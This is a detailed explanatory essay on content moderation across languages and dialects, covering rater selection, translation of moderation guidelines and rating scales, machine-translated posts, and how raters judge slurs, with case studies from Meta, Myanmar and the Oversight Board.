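In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about its restrictions on Palestinian speech and about antisemitic posts. Meta then commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its moderation during the crisis. The review, published in 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, relative to the number of users.

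BSR suggested two possible causes for Meta to investigate. The software that flags posts may have made more mistakes on Palestinian Arabic, and Arabic posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understood the dialect. The online summary, BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, is more definite and gives insufficient routing by dialect or regional expertise as an example of unintentional bias. Keleg and colleagues go further, citing the review as showing that misrouting contributed to unjust moderation. BSR considered Meta's data too unreliable to publish in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how many removals were due to misrouting.

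Better routing would not have been enough. On the busiest days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta's own staff told BSR that it had too few reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew. A queue reserved for speakers of Palestinian Arabic would have grown very long, and Meta would have had to either let posts wait or pass them to a Moroccan reviewer. It is better to make that choice before a crisis. Wrong removals also had lasting effects. Each one counted as a strike against the user, which could make the account harder to find and stayed in place unless the user appealed.

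One of the worst mistakes happened when an employee of Meta's outsourcing operation, copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Avoiding this mistake required some knowledge of Jerusalem, which a person can have without speaking any dialect of Arabic.

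Lawfare reported that Meta said it would implement ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and another four in part. Meta was still assessing six and declined one.

### Telling raters which dialect they are reading

Sap and colleagues tried a cheaper remedy than finding new raters. They had three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, judge 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked the third group to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

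| What the workers saw | "Could be offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to you" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the decreases were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Knowing the dialect changed the workers' estimates of how other people might react, but it didn't reliably change their own reactions. A project that asks raters for their personal opinions may therefore gain little from naming the dialect.

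Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers did not compare their answters with those of people who speak the dialect. Some workers may have realised that a phrase was harmless, but others, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, may just have wanted not to seem prejudiced. Those workers would also give lower ratings to tweets in the dialect that really were abusive.

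The errors are worth correcting because classifiers trained on the labels learn them. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on an existing set of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. Among tweets the crowdworkers had judged inoffensive, it wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white Americans. The true gap could be larger if the crowdworkers had also mislabelled some harmless tweets as offensive, since these figures leave those tweets out.

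A note about a post's dialect helps a rater interpret it only if the rater can already mostly read the post. Most Americans can follow "I saw his ass yesterday" once they know how the speaker uses "his ass." Telling a Moroccan rater that a post is Yemeni won't explain what *zamel* means there, though it may persuade them to look the word up or pass the post to another rater.

### Language learners as raters

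Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*, tested whether annotation requires native speakers by recruiting 36 people who were learning English, Korean or Indonesian. The learners decided whether a text was positive or negative, found names, judged whether one sentence followed from another, and answered questions about a passage. Half of the setups allowed a dictionary and the other half supplied a machine translation.

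| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes for 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 4.1 |
| Learners with a dictionary | 7.72 | 6.9 |
| Learners with a machine translation | 7.31 | 6.5 |

Taking a majority vote among learners closed most of their gap with native speakers. The learners' majority got 21.5 of 120 labels wrong on average, against 19 for a majority of native speakers. Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones. Beginners tended to get the harder questions wrong, but they learned vocabulary as they worked.

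These results support using learners for tasks such as finding place names in Indonesian news. They are much weaker evidence about moderation, because Yoo and colleagues removed toxic and controversial texts before they started. Even with the remaining texts, learners had trouble with culture-dependent phrases and questions that needed background knowledge. A majority vote helps when raters make different mistakes, but it won't catch a slur that none of them knows.

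Most Arabic courses teach the standard variety, and Bergman and Diab note that people who have taken them often struggle to talk to native speakers. These learners could help label the 6,000 posts in the routing example that are close to Standard Arabic, if the label doesn't depend on local knowledge, but they should not label the other 4,000.

### Testing for dialect and local knowledge

Asking candidates which dialects they know is a weak test, because such answers predicted performance poorly in Abu Farha and Magdy's study. Many Arabs understand Egyptian Arabic from the media well enough to consider themselves fluent but still miss local expressions. Bergman and Diab advise testing each variety separately and including questions about the country. If the guidelines are in English, candidates should also take an English test.

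Candidates can pass a test by luck if it asks only for labels. With two labels to choose from, about one in 18 people who guessed every answer would get at least eight out of ten right. It is safer to have candidates explain in their own words what a post says, who it is about and why someone might object to it, because a candidate who has recognised only one insult can't do that. Someone from the place the posts come from has to mark the answers, which takes longer, but the company does it only once per rater.

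Such a test works best with posts whose writers have explained what they meant. It should include words like *zamel*, which a candidate from the wrong country will explain confidently and incorrectly. It should also include posts from neighbouring dialects, with the question Abdul-Mageed and colleagues asked their raters: could someone who speaks one of your country's dialects have written this? They allowed "not sure" as an answer, and a recruiter should count it in a candidate's favour when the post is foreign, because a rater who never admits to being unsure won't send back misrouted posts.

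Testing raters' local knowledge takes separate questions, and these go out of date. For example, a post might call a minister by a nickname that people started using last month. A rater who grew up in the country but left ten years ago may speak the dialect perfectly and still not know who the post is about. This part of the test is worth repeating every few months, and after an election or an outbreak of violence.

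Researchers can also recruit raters through organisations that already know them. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of online abuse against women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, built with civil society groups in Jordan, French-speaking West Africa and Kenya. The raters were native speakers from these regions who belonged to the groups or worked with them as consultants. All were women, since women are the main targets. Each language had two raters and a more experienced third person who settled disagreements.

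The raters trained before they started, and after each of the first two batches they met with the researchers to discuss posts on which the raters had disagreed. At one meeting, they found that the guidelines didn't cover insulting a man with a slur meant for women. The researchers added a rule, and the raters reviewed their earlier labels. A company that sends posts to an outsourcing firm and gets back only a spreadsheet may never discover such a gap in its guidelines.

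Even these raters often disagreed, including on the first question, whether a post was about women or other vulnerable groups at all. On a scale that corrects for chance much as kappa does, agreement was 0.66 for French, 0.55 for Swahili and 0.40 for Arabic. Zhang and colleagues say agreement was moderate because the task is subjective and difficult. The matching was also fairly coarse. By their count, 228 million people in Africa speak French, in varieties shaped by many local languages, and two raters can't have grown up with all of these varieties.

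### When speakers are few

When a company can find only one or two people who speak a dialect, it should first stop giving them posts that others could label. Suppose Gulf users wrote a fifth of the 10,000 posts in the routing example. The company's only Gulf rater would have to read 2,000 posts if every post went to a native speaker, but 800 if other raters labeled the posts close to Standard Arabic.

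Zhang and colleagues saved their raters' time in a different way. They had collected about 19,000 posts, far more than six raters could label carefully. They trained a model on the first labels and chose posts that it classified with low confidence or that were unlike those the raters had already seen. The raters labelled 3,022 posts in all. The method suits a team building a training set, but it doesn't help moderators, who must decide on every post they receive.

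For some languages, learners may be the only raters available in large numbers. Yoo and colleagues give the example of Irish, which about 73,000 people speak daily and more than a million are learning. On the Korean island of Jeju, most people who still speak Jejueo are elderly, and researchers could reach younger, less fluent islanders more easily. Such raters can label the plain material with a dictionary, so that the few fluent speakers can concentrate on insults, jokes and politics.

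Openly available AI models may be poor substitutes for native-speaking raters. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five such moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a single native speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Strong commercial models might do better, but a company would need native speakers to test them.

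If none of this produces useful labels, Bergman and Diab recommend covering fewer varieties. A research team without Gulf raters can leave Gulf Arabic out of its dataset and say so, which is more honest than including guesses. A platform can't do the same, because people in Kuwait will keep posting even if no one at the company understands them. It has to decide in advance how to handle posts that no available moderator can read. In most cases, the safer rule is probably to leave a post up until someone can read it, with an exception for possible threats to life.

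## Translating guidelines, rating scales and the content itself

When nobody at a company can read a post, a moderator can put it through a translation tool and judge the English version. Companies also often write their guidelines in English, so a rater who thinks in Amharic has to work out what the rules mean. If raters score posts instead of sorting them, someone has to translate the labels on the scale, such as "slightly offensive".

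A badly translated rule or scale can spoil every label that depends on it, while a badly translated post usually spoils only one. Kappa won't reveal the problem if all the raters use the same wording.

### Terms that don't carry over

Thant Sin Oo et al. (2020) point out that the Burmese term for "hate speech" is a recent coinage, translated directly from English, and that people in Myanmar disagree about its meaning. People in Western countries disagree about the English term too, but a Burmese rater who has to label "hate speech" without a definition also has little everyday usage to rely on.

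The label "toxic" is hard to translate because English speakers use the word for people and comments as well as poisons. A translator who picks the dictionary word may end up asking raters whether a comment is poisonous. "Offensive" can describe bad manners, a remark that hurts one reader or an attack on a whole people. If a language has a separate word for each, the translator has to choose, and the choice affects what raters flag. It is safer to translate a sentence that explains the label, such as "this comment would make some people leave the conversation".

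The most detailed evidence on translated rules comes from Internews' *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?* (2023). Internews, a non-profit that supports local media, and Localization Lab asked two translators per language to review Facebook's rules in Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi, and YouTube's in the same languages except Amharic. Facebook's Amharic version was so poor that the reviewers had to read the English to understand it.

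In the Arabic translation of Facebook's rules, a rule against "calls" to bring weapons to certain places became a rule about phone calls. The wording for people with a protected status became "attributes with protected rights", which the reviewers found unclear. In the Amharic translation, the sentence about protecting migrants from severe attacks referred to them as *met'ē*, a derogatory word for outsiders that politicians had used in Ethiopia's civil conflict. A reader could reasonably conclude that Facebook allowed the word.

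These are the rules that Facebook and YouTube publish for users, but moderators work from more detailed internal guidance. Internews also chose Amharic and Bengali partly because it had heard that those translations were bad. The review therefore shows what kinds of mistakes companies let through, but not how common they are across languages or how many wrong moderation decisions they cause.

Examples can mislead raters even when the translation is correct. Facebook illustrated derogatory speech with "cows", "monkeys" and "potato". Hindus venerate cows, so a Bengali rater who learns from this list will look for a comparison that may not be an insult, and won't learn to recognize "Malaun", the slur for Bengali Hindus. A list of English insults also won't alert raters to words that are harmless in English but insulting in another language. English speakers associate doves with peace, but the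 Basque word for dove, *uso*, is also a slur against effeminate men, according to Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023).

### Accurate wording and equivalent meaning

A translation can be accurate, in that its words mean what the original words mean, without being equivalent, which requires that raters in both languages end up judging the same thing. Facebook's Bengali rules translated "places of worship" as *upāsanā sthala*, which would be correct by the dictionary. But the reviewers said that the term refers to Hindu places of worship and that Muslims don't use it for mosques. A Muslim rater might therefore wonder whether the rule covers threats against mosques.

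A translator may have to depart from the English to make a rule equivalent. The Bengali text, for example, could list temples, mosques and churches. Facebook named Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, as an example of a dangerous individual, and several of the reviewers had to ask who he was. Replacing him with a bomber whom Ethiopians know would make the rule clearer, but in a country coming out of a civil war, almost any name will look like an accusation against one side. A short description ("a man who killed 168 people by bombing a government building") avoids that.

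Sometimes the English source text is unclear. Facebook had separate rules for "high", "mid" and "lower" severity violence without defining these levels, and YouTube prohibited both "excessive" and "heavy" profanity. Translators have to guess at the difference, and they will probably guess differently. Platforms need to define such terms in English before anyone translates the policy.

### Facebook's rulebook

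An employee gave more than 1,400 pages of Facebook's internal rules to reporters for The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2018). Every other Tuesday, several dozen employees met in California to decide what users could say. They were mostly young engineers and lawyers, and few had experience of the regions concerned, according to the companion piece *5 Takeaways From Facebook’s Leaked Moderation Documents*. Facebook sent the rules to at least 7,500 moderators as slides and spreadsheets. The guidance on hate speech alone ran to 200 pages.

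The slides on the Balkans appeared to be for English speakers relying on Google Translate. One of them gave the name of Ratko Mladic, a Bosnian Serb general and war criminal, as "Rodney Young". A moderator searching for that name would be unlikely to find posts praising Mladic. The same file also described him as a fugitive seven years after his arrest, an error unrelated to translation. Facebook confirmed that the documents were genuine but said it had updated some of them and used them only for training. Moderators said they consulted them every day.

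In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on disputed removals, considered an Instagram post about Arabic words used against effeminate men, which the user wanted to reclaim. Meta had removed the post, then decided after further reviews that this was a mistake. The Board noted that Meta's internal guidance existed only in English and often relied on features of American English that may not apply to Arabic. It recommended translating the guidance into Modern Standard Arabic, although the summary on the Board's website instead mentions the "dialects of Arabic used by its content moderators". Modern Standard Arabic seems better for the rules, but the examples of slurs need to be in dialect.

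Meta declined to translate its guidance for reviewers. It explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post*, a page last updated in June 2023, that all its reviewers are fluent in English and that the guidance changes constantly, so translations would lag behind and might be unreliable. Meta preferred to use one English text and supplement it with lists of local terms.

Delay is a reasonable worry, because if the rules change every two weeks and a careful translation takes three, Arabic reviewers will always be working from an old version. But if the rules stay in English, each reviewer has to translate them mentally to apply them to an Arabic post. Moderators said in 2018 that they had eight to ten seconds to do this, and nobody checks or records how they do it. Two reviewers in the same office may understand "redemption" differently, and the company will only see that their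 labels differ.

Meta could translate the parts that rarely change, such as definitions and exceptions, and send out urgent updates in English until they are translated. It could also test its claim by giving half of a group of bilingual reviewers the English text and the other half a good Arabic translation. Both halves would label the same posts, and experts would compare their mistakes.

### Judging in a second language

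The language of a question can affect the answer even when people understand it. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist Albert Costa and colleagues, people decided whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Those who read the question in a foreign language were more willing to push him than those who read it in their native language. Later meta-analyses have generally found a small effect that depends on the type of dilemma. Researchers still disagree about the cause. A foreign language may dull people's emotions, or it may make the rule against killing come to mind less readily.

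We can't predict from this that English guidelines make moderators more lenient, because deciding whether an insult breaks a rule is very different from deciding whether to kill someone, and the post may be in the moderator's own language even if the rule isn't. A related question, how strongly people feel swear words in a second language, matters most for rating insults. Still, a project that wants personal reactions should ask for them in the raters' first language. If that is impossible, it should at least use the same language arrangement for every group it compares.

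### How survey researchers translate

Survey researchers have long had to ask the same question in many languages, and they have developed a procedure called team translation. It has five steps, illustrated here with the rule about "calls" to bring weapons:

1. **Translation.** Two translators work separately. One might write "phone calls" and the other "appeals".
2. **Review.** They compare their versions with somebody who knows the policy, and notice that they have understood "calls" differently.
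3. **Adjudication.** One person decides on the final wording, after asking the authors of the policy about anything ambiguous.
4. **Pretesting.** A few raters explain the rule in their own words and use it to label some posts. If one of them asks how to listen to a user's phone calls, the wording needs more work.
5. **Documentation.** The team records what it chose and why, so that the next translator doesn't reverse the decision.

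The two translators should come from different parts of the language community. Facebook's Bengali rules mostly followed the usage of West Bengal in India, and a second translator from Bangladesh would probably have noticed this.

Back-translation is cheaper. A translator who hasn't seen the original turns the translated text back into English, and someone compares the two English versions. The errors that Internews found give a good idea of what this would catch:

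| Original English | Published translation | What would probably come back |
|---|---|---|
| "Calls" to bring weapons | Arabic for "phone calls" | "Phone calls", so the error is obvious |
| "Community Standards" | Amharic for roughly "levels of society" | "Levels of society", so the error is obvious |
| "Immediate family" | Bengali for "prompt" family | Possibly "immediate family", which looks correct |
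| "Migrants" | Amharic *met'ē* | Possibly "migrants", without the insult |
| "Places of worship" | A Bengali term for Hindu ones | "Places of worship", which looks correct |
| "Timothy McVeigh" | The same name | The same name, which nobody in the target country may recognise |

Back-translation is good at catching changes to the facts, but it can miss a word's tone or that only one religious group uses the word. It can even favour clumsy translations, because a phrase that copies English word for word is easy to turn back into English. A skilled back-translator may also guess what the original meant and fix a mistake without mentioning it. Back-translation is a useful check for missing sentences and reversed rules, but it can't replace pretesting the translation on raters.

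### When the same score means different things

Suppose a developer asks raters in two countries to score remarks from 1 ("not offensive") to 5 ("extremely offensive"), with 3 as "offensive". Raters in the first country read the scale in English, and those in the second read a translation that replaces "offensive" with a word closer to "wounding". Both groups find a joke about a politician's weight rude and slightly hurtful. The English speakers give it a 3, but the others give it a 2 because they wouldn't call it wounding. The developer wrongly concludes that people in the second country are more tolerant of insults.

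Anchor items can reveal the mistake. These are items that both groups rate, and that the developer has good reason to expect both groups to judge alike. Short descriptions of everyday situations work better than real posts, which may depend on local knowledge. The average scores below are invented:

| Item | English scale | Translated scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor: a man calls a colleague stupid in a meeting | 2.9 | 2.2 | −0.7 |
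| Anchor: a customer tells a shopkeeper to learn to count | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Anchor: a man tells his neighbours that he hopes their house burns down | 4.6 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| A post mocking a religious leader | 2.4 | 3.6 | +1.2 |

The second group scores all three anchors about 0.7 lower, which suggests that the words on its scale are stronger. It still scores the post about the religious leader 1.2 higher, and adding back the 0.7 raises that difference to about 1.9. In this case, the bad scale made a real disagreement about religion look smaller than it was.

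Adding a constant is only a rough correction. A shift at one end of the scale may be smaller at the other, since nobody can go below 1 or above 5. Using the anchors to find the problem, changing the wording and then running the anchors again is better.

Anchors also can't rule out that the second group is really more tolerant of all the situations. To check this, the developer can randomly give bilingual raters from one country either the English or the translated scale. If the gap also appears between these raters, differences between countries can't explain it, and the scale's wording is the likely cause. The language itself may have some effect, as with the footbridge, and bilingual people may not be typical of their country, but together with the anchors this is fairly strong evidence.

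Yes-or-no labels have the same weakness. If "offensive" is translated as "wounding", raters will flag fewer posts, and the developer won't have a scale on which to see the shift. Anchors work here too, because the developer can compare the share of raters in each group who flag them.

A confusing rating scale will still be confusing after it is translated. Internews had its own reviewers score translations from 1 to 5, and described 3 ("neutral") as a translation that was accurate and acceptable but didn't make sense. Because the scale combined accuracy and clarity, it had no suitable score for a text that was inaccurate but easy to read. The two need to be split into separate scales before translation.

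### Judging a translated post

In August 2017 a Facebook user wrote in Burmese that people should kill every "kalar" they saw in Myanmar and leave none alive. The word is a slur for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reported that Facebook's translation tool translated the post as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

Facebook replied that it was working on its translations and that it used a different system to detect hate speech. The example shows what an English-speaking moderator would have seen, but it doesn't prove that a moderator read the sentence about the rainbow and left the post up, because the tool was a feature for users. The sentence is odd but grammatical and harmless, so a moderator in a hurry would have little reason to ask for help. Gibberish would have been more likely to prompt a request.

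According to Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (2025), a leaked document from 2022 shows that Facebook ran borderline posts through Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could judge them. Lien and Vishwanath showed four Mandarin phrases from the document to people in Taiwan, and Facebook's translations of them to people in the United States. They asked both groups whether each phrase broke rules on hate speech, violence, nudity or sexual solicitation. After removing people who objected to more than one harmless sentence, they had answers from 88 people in Taiwan and 175 in the US.

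| What the phrase means, according to the researchers | Google's version | Who objected more often |
|---|---|---|
| "You go die" | "Monkey" | Taiwan |
| "Devious woman" | "Thief" | Taiwan |
| Members of a temple procession troupe are hooligans when they take their clothes off | People without clothes are basically thugs | Taiwan, but the difference was not significant |
| "Dead Chung's fans" | "Die loyal fans" | United States |

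Google seems to have translated a death wish as "monkey" because the phrase begins with the character for monkey. The row about fans shows the opposite error, in which a bad translation makes a post look worse. It also shows why one native speaker's reading is not enough. The researcher took the phrase to refer to a dead person called Chung, but in everyday Mandarin it means "diehard fans". If people in Taiwan read it that way, that could explain why they objected less.

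Lien and Vishwanath conclude that machine translation changes how people judge content. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because the two groups differed both in country and in what they read. Americans might have disagreed with Taiwanese respondents even about a perfect translation. Adding a group of Americans who read good translations would have separated the two causes. The researchers had already written those translations but didn't show them to anyone. Four phrases are also too few to estimate how often moderators make mistakes, and Facebook had already classed all four as borderline.

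Doing without translation can be worse. A moderator told The New York Times about an office-wide rule to approve any post that nobody present could read. Facebook said this would violate its procedures. Approving an unread post takes it out of the queue, when it could instead be left up until someone can read it.

A rater who knows some of the language should see the original as well as the translation, since the learners in Yoo and colleagues' experiment did no better with a machine translation than with a dictionary. A rater who knows none of the language can at least compare the output of two translation tools. If the translations differ as much as "monkey" and "go and die", the post should go to someone who speaks the language.

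Checking removed posts won't uncover mistranslations like the rainbow. Suppose moderators read translations of 10,000 posts, including 100 calls to violence, and the translation tool makes 20 of those calls look harmless. The moderators remove the other 80. The 20 mistranslated calls are among the 9,920 posts left up, and a random sample of 500 of these posts would contain about one. Searching the original text of the remaining posts for known slurs and words for killing is likely to find more mistranslated calls for the same effort, though it will miss any that use new words.

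### When a model reads the post

Language models now do much of this reading. Meta used them for about half of its human review requests in 2025 and plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta claims that its systems cover the languages of 98% of people online and that they previously covered about 80 languages, according to Infobae's *Meta planea reducir la presencia de revisores de contenido externos* (2026).

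A model can cover a language without judging posts in it accurately, though. Meta reports that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes employees' complaints that the models miss nuance, especially outside English. Both could be right. Suppose human reviewers made mistakes equally often in major and smaller languages. If 90% of the test posts were in major languages, where the models made 16% fewer mistakes than people, and the rest were in smaller ones, where they made 14% more, the average would still be 13% fewer. Figures for each language would be needed to tell whether the models do worse in some of them.

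A model may also rely on English without showing a translation to anyone. Developers often have too little text in a language such as Amharic to train a separate system, so they use a multilingual model that applies what it has learned mostly from English. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rest of World in 2023 that such a model cannot understand Amharic without English as an intermediary. Newer models translate much better than the tools of 2018 or 2022, but text that mixes languages can still cause errors. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) describes research in which a single Yorùbá word in an English prompt was enough to produce mistranslations or irrelevant answers. Some meaning can be lost even earlier, when the text is cleaned up. Specialists interviewed for *Think Outside the Data*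 blamed critical errors partly on standard cleaning methods, which developers had designed for English.

The Decoder adds that Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Some of those decisions may be based on a misunderstood English rule or a bad translation, and Meta can exclude decisions about translated posts only if it recorded which decisions those were. Translated preference pairs raise a similar problem.

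### Checklists

For the guidelines:

- Fix vague English terms before translating them.
- Explain each label in a full sentence, and translate the sentence.
- Use two translators from different parts of the language community, and have someone who knows the policy settle their disagreements.
- Collect examples from real posts in the target language instead of translating English insults.
- Ask raters to explain the rules in their own words before they start.
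- Put a version number and date on every translation, and tell raters which text applies when it is out of date.

For the rating scale:

- Measure one thing per scale.
- Have both groups rate the same anchor items before comparing their scores.
- If the anchors differ, test both scales on bilingual raters and reword the translation.

For the content:

- Show the original next to the translation, with known slurs marked.
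- Let raters answer "I can't tell from this translation", and send those posts to a speaker of the language.
- Record that the rater read a translation, and which tool produced it.
- Search the posts that raters left up for dangerous words in the original language.
- Report error rates separately for each language, including when a model does the rating.

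## Rating slurs, insults and sarcasm

A rater can translate every word of an insult correctly and still not know how much it hurts, who the target is or whether the writer meant it. With slurs, which insult people for belonging to a group, a rater may miss a word that is abusive only where the post comes from, or flag one that is harmless there or that its targets have adopted for themselves.

Outsiders can easily miss ethnic slurs because these vary with who lives in a country. *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,046 native speakers in 17 countries to write down every taboo word they could think of, and had other native speakers rate the words. Sexual insults ranked high almost everywhere, and slurs for Black and Jewish people ranked high in many countries. Other slurs were local, such as those for Mexicans in the United States, Pakistanis in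 Britain and Arabs in Belgium. An American who has learned Dutch and moderates Belgian posts would probably recognise the sexual insults but could miss the slur for Arabs.

Raters could wrongly flag the phrase "burn flags not fags", an example from *Hard Questions* (Allan, 2017), a statement of Facebook's hate speech policy. The writer may be attacking gay people, reclaiming the slur or calling for a protest. In British English, where "fag" can mean a cigarette, the writer may be urging people to stop smoking.

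### "Kalar" in Myanmar

In Burmese, "kalar" is a slur for people of South Asian origin, and Buddhist nationalists use it against Muslims. The same syllables appear in ordinary words, such as *kalar htaing* (chair). Others are *kalar pae* (lentils) and *kala-awe thee* (a very hot chilli), according to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*.

In May 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained the word "kalar" and suspending people who used it. The AFP report *Facebook 'ban' of anti-Muslim slur sparks Myanmar outcry* (The Express Tribune, 2017) describes the uproar that followed. One man said Facebook had suspended him for joking about eating Indian bean soup while sitting in a chair, according to EFF's *Who Owns a Word?* Screenshots in Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) show other posts that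 Facebook took down. One read, "So if you are a doctor, do you cure people?" The Burmese verb for "cure" followed by the question particle is spelled the same as "kalar", though the post has nothing to do with ethnicity.

A Burmese speaker would hardly mistake that question for a slur, so software that matched letters probably removed it. Allan didn't say whether people or software had made the mistakes. Facebook's policy was to remove the word only when someone used it to attack a person or group, and Allan blamed the mistakes on the difficulty of understanding context. He wrote that Facebook had since been able to apply the policy correctly, but EFF said that Facebook often removed posts containing the word whatever the context. The screenshots can't show how many ordinary posts disappeared, because some users wrote about chairs and curry to see what would happen.

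The policy itself was sensible, and applying much of it doesn't require a Burmese speaker. Suppose 1,000 posts contain the letters of "kalar" (the numbers are invented). In 700, the letters are part of another word, such as the Burmese for "chair". The other 300 contain "kalar" itself, and 200 of those attack someone. Deleting everything removes 800 harmless posts along with the 200 attacks. A list of innocent words, which an outside rater or a simple program can apply, reduces the wrong removals to 100. The company then needs someone to review only the remaining 300 posts, who can tell an attack from a post that quotes the word to object to it or uses it in an older, neutral sense.

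WIRED reports that angry users also blamed the removal policy on members of Myanmar's tech community who had been helping Facebook find dangerous posts. The slur still appeared on the site after the removals. That August a user posted the call to kill every "kalar" that Facebook's translation tool turned into a sentence about a rainbow. Hate speech remains a problem in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) counted 612 actionable posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok during a year of monitoring.

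A word can also become more abusive over time. Ukrainians have long called Russians *moskal* ("Muscovite"), and Russians have called Ukrainians *khokhol* ("topknot"). After fighting began in 2014, people in each country started to report the other side's word as hate speech. Facebook reviewed the matter, agreed that both words were hate speech and began removing them, which was unpopular on both sides at first. A moderator who left the region in 2010 would have known both words but might still have treated them as slang.

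### Slurs that people use about themselves

Facebook's 2017 policy allowed people to post a photo of themselves with the hashtag #dyke, but not to attack a lesbian with the same word. In Italy, LGBT activists use *frocio*, roughly "faggot", to denounce homophobia. A rater applying a policy like Facebook's has to know who is speaking and why. Allan admitted that Facebook often couldn't see the friendships that would help explain a post. EFF reported that Facebook frequently removed posts containing "dyke".

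People also repeat slurs to expose them. In 2016 the activist Shaun King posted hate mail he had received, and Facebook removed it before recognising that he was condemning it. Raters are less likely to make this mistake if the form asks how the writer uses the word as well as whether the word is there:

| Use | What a rater can look for |
|---|---|
| Attacking someone | "You" or "they", or the name of a person or group |
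| Describing oneself | "I" or "we", a selfie, a pride hashtag |
| Quoting in order to object | A screenshot, quotation marks, a comment condemning the word |
| Meaning something else | A compound such as "chair", or a sense from another dialect |

These clues are sometimes missing or misleading. A bully can put an insult in quotation marks, and an activist may post *frocio* without explanation because all their followers understand it. An Italian rater who knows the word only as an insult could misread that post as easily as a foreigner could.

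### China or the Chinese?

In April 2021, two months after the military coup in Myanmar, a user posted in Burmese about ways to cut off the army's money. One sentence complained about the treatment of people in Hong Kong and included *sout ta-yote*, which Facebook translated as "fucking Chinese". Facebook's rules banned swearing at people because of their nationality but not attacks on countries, and Burmese uses *ta-yote* for both China and the Chinese.

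The Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot*, a decision from the same year, describes how Facebook handled the post. Four reviewers on its Burmese team looked at the post or a copy of it, and all judged it hate speech. The Board asked two other Burmese speakers, one inside Myanmar and one outside. Both said without hesitation that the word referred to the state, and noted that the post used terms that Myanmar's government and the Chinese embassy use for each other. Half a million people had seen the post, and none had reported it. The Board ordered Facebook to restore it.

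The four reviewers and the Board's two translators could have read the Burmese sentence the same way and still given different answers, because they had different tasks. The translators had to say what the word meant. Facebook had an unpublished rule that the phrase counted as an attack on both the people and the country unless the user made clear that it meant only the country, so the reviewers had to decide whether the user had done that. The Board thought the rest of the post did make the meaning clear, and it questioned whether Facebook had given its reviewers adequate guidance and training. It asked for the internal rules to be available in the language moderators work in, a year before it made a similar recommendation in the case about Arabic slurs.

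Facebook had reasons to be cautious, citing reports of growing anti-Chinese feeling and an alleged arson attack on a Chinese-financed factory in which several Chinese people were injured, trapped or killed. But when a language has one word for a state and its people, a rule that treats ambiguous posts as attacks on the people will remove a lot of criticism of foreign governments. Translating the post wouldn't have helped an English-speaking reviewer much, since "the Chinese" is ambiguous in English too.

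The label also ended up in training data, because the first reviewer was labelling a copy of the post in a sample for training a classifier. Facebook deleted the copy because it was labelled "hate speech", and an automated account then found the original and sent it for review. The Board told Facebook to mark the post as acceptable if the company used it for training.

### How strong an insult seems

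Many moderators judge insults in English, their second language. In *Thirty shades of offensiveness* (2016), Dewaele asked 1,159 native speakers and 1,165 foreign-language users of English to rate 30 words and expressions from 1 to 5 in an online questionnaire. The items ranged from "daft" to "cunt", and most appeared in a short sentence such as "What a jerk!"

Second-language users rated most of the words as more offensive than native speakers did, even though earlier studies had found that swear words carry less emotional force in a foreign language. Some of the largest gaps were for mild insults such as "jerk" and "idiot". The second-language users underrated only the strongest word, "cunt". Dewaele suggests that teachers warn learners about bad words, and that learners put all of them in one dangerous category without learning how they differ. A moderator who groups insults this way may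 remove "What an idiot!" and fail to treat the worst insult as exceptional.

More experience with English seems to help only somewhat. Respondents who considered themselves more proficient rated several strong words higher and several mild ones lower. Those who had lived in an English-speaking country rated only six of the 30 words significantly differently from those who had not. According to Dewaele's summary, Jay and Janschewitz found no overall difference between native and non-native students in Los Angeles in *The pragmatics of swearing*, though the native speakers' ratings covered a wider range. The non-native students had spent an average of 11 years in the United States.

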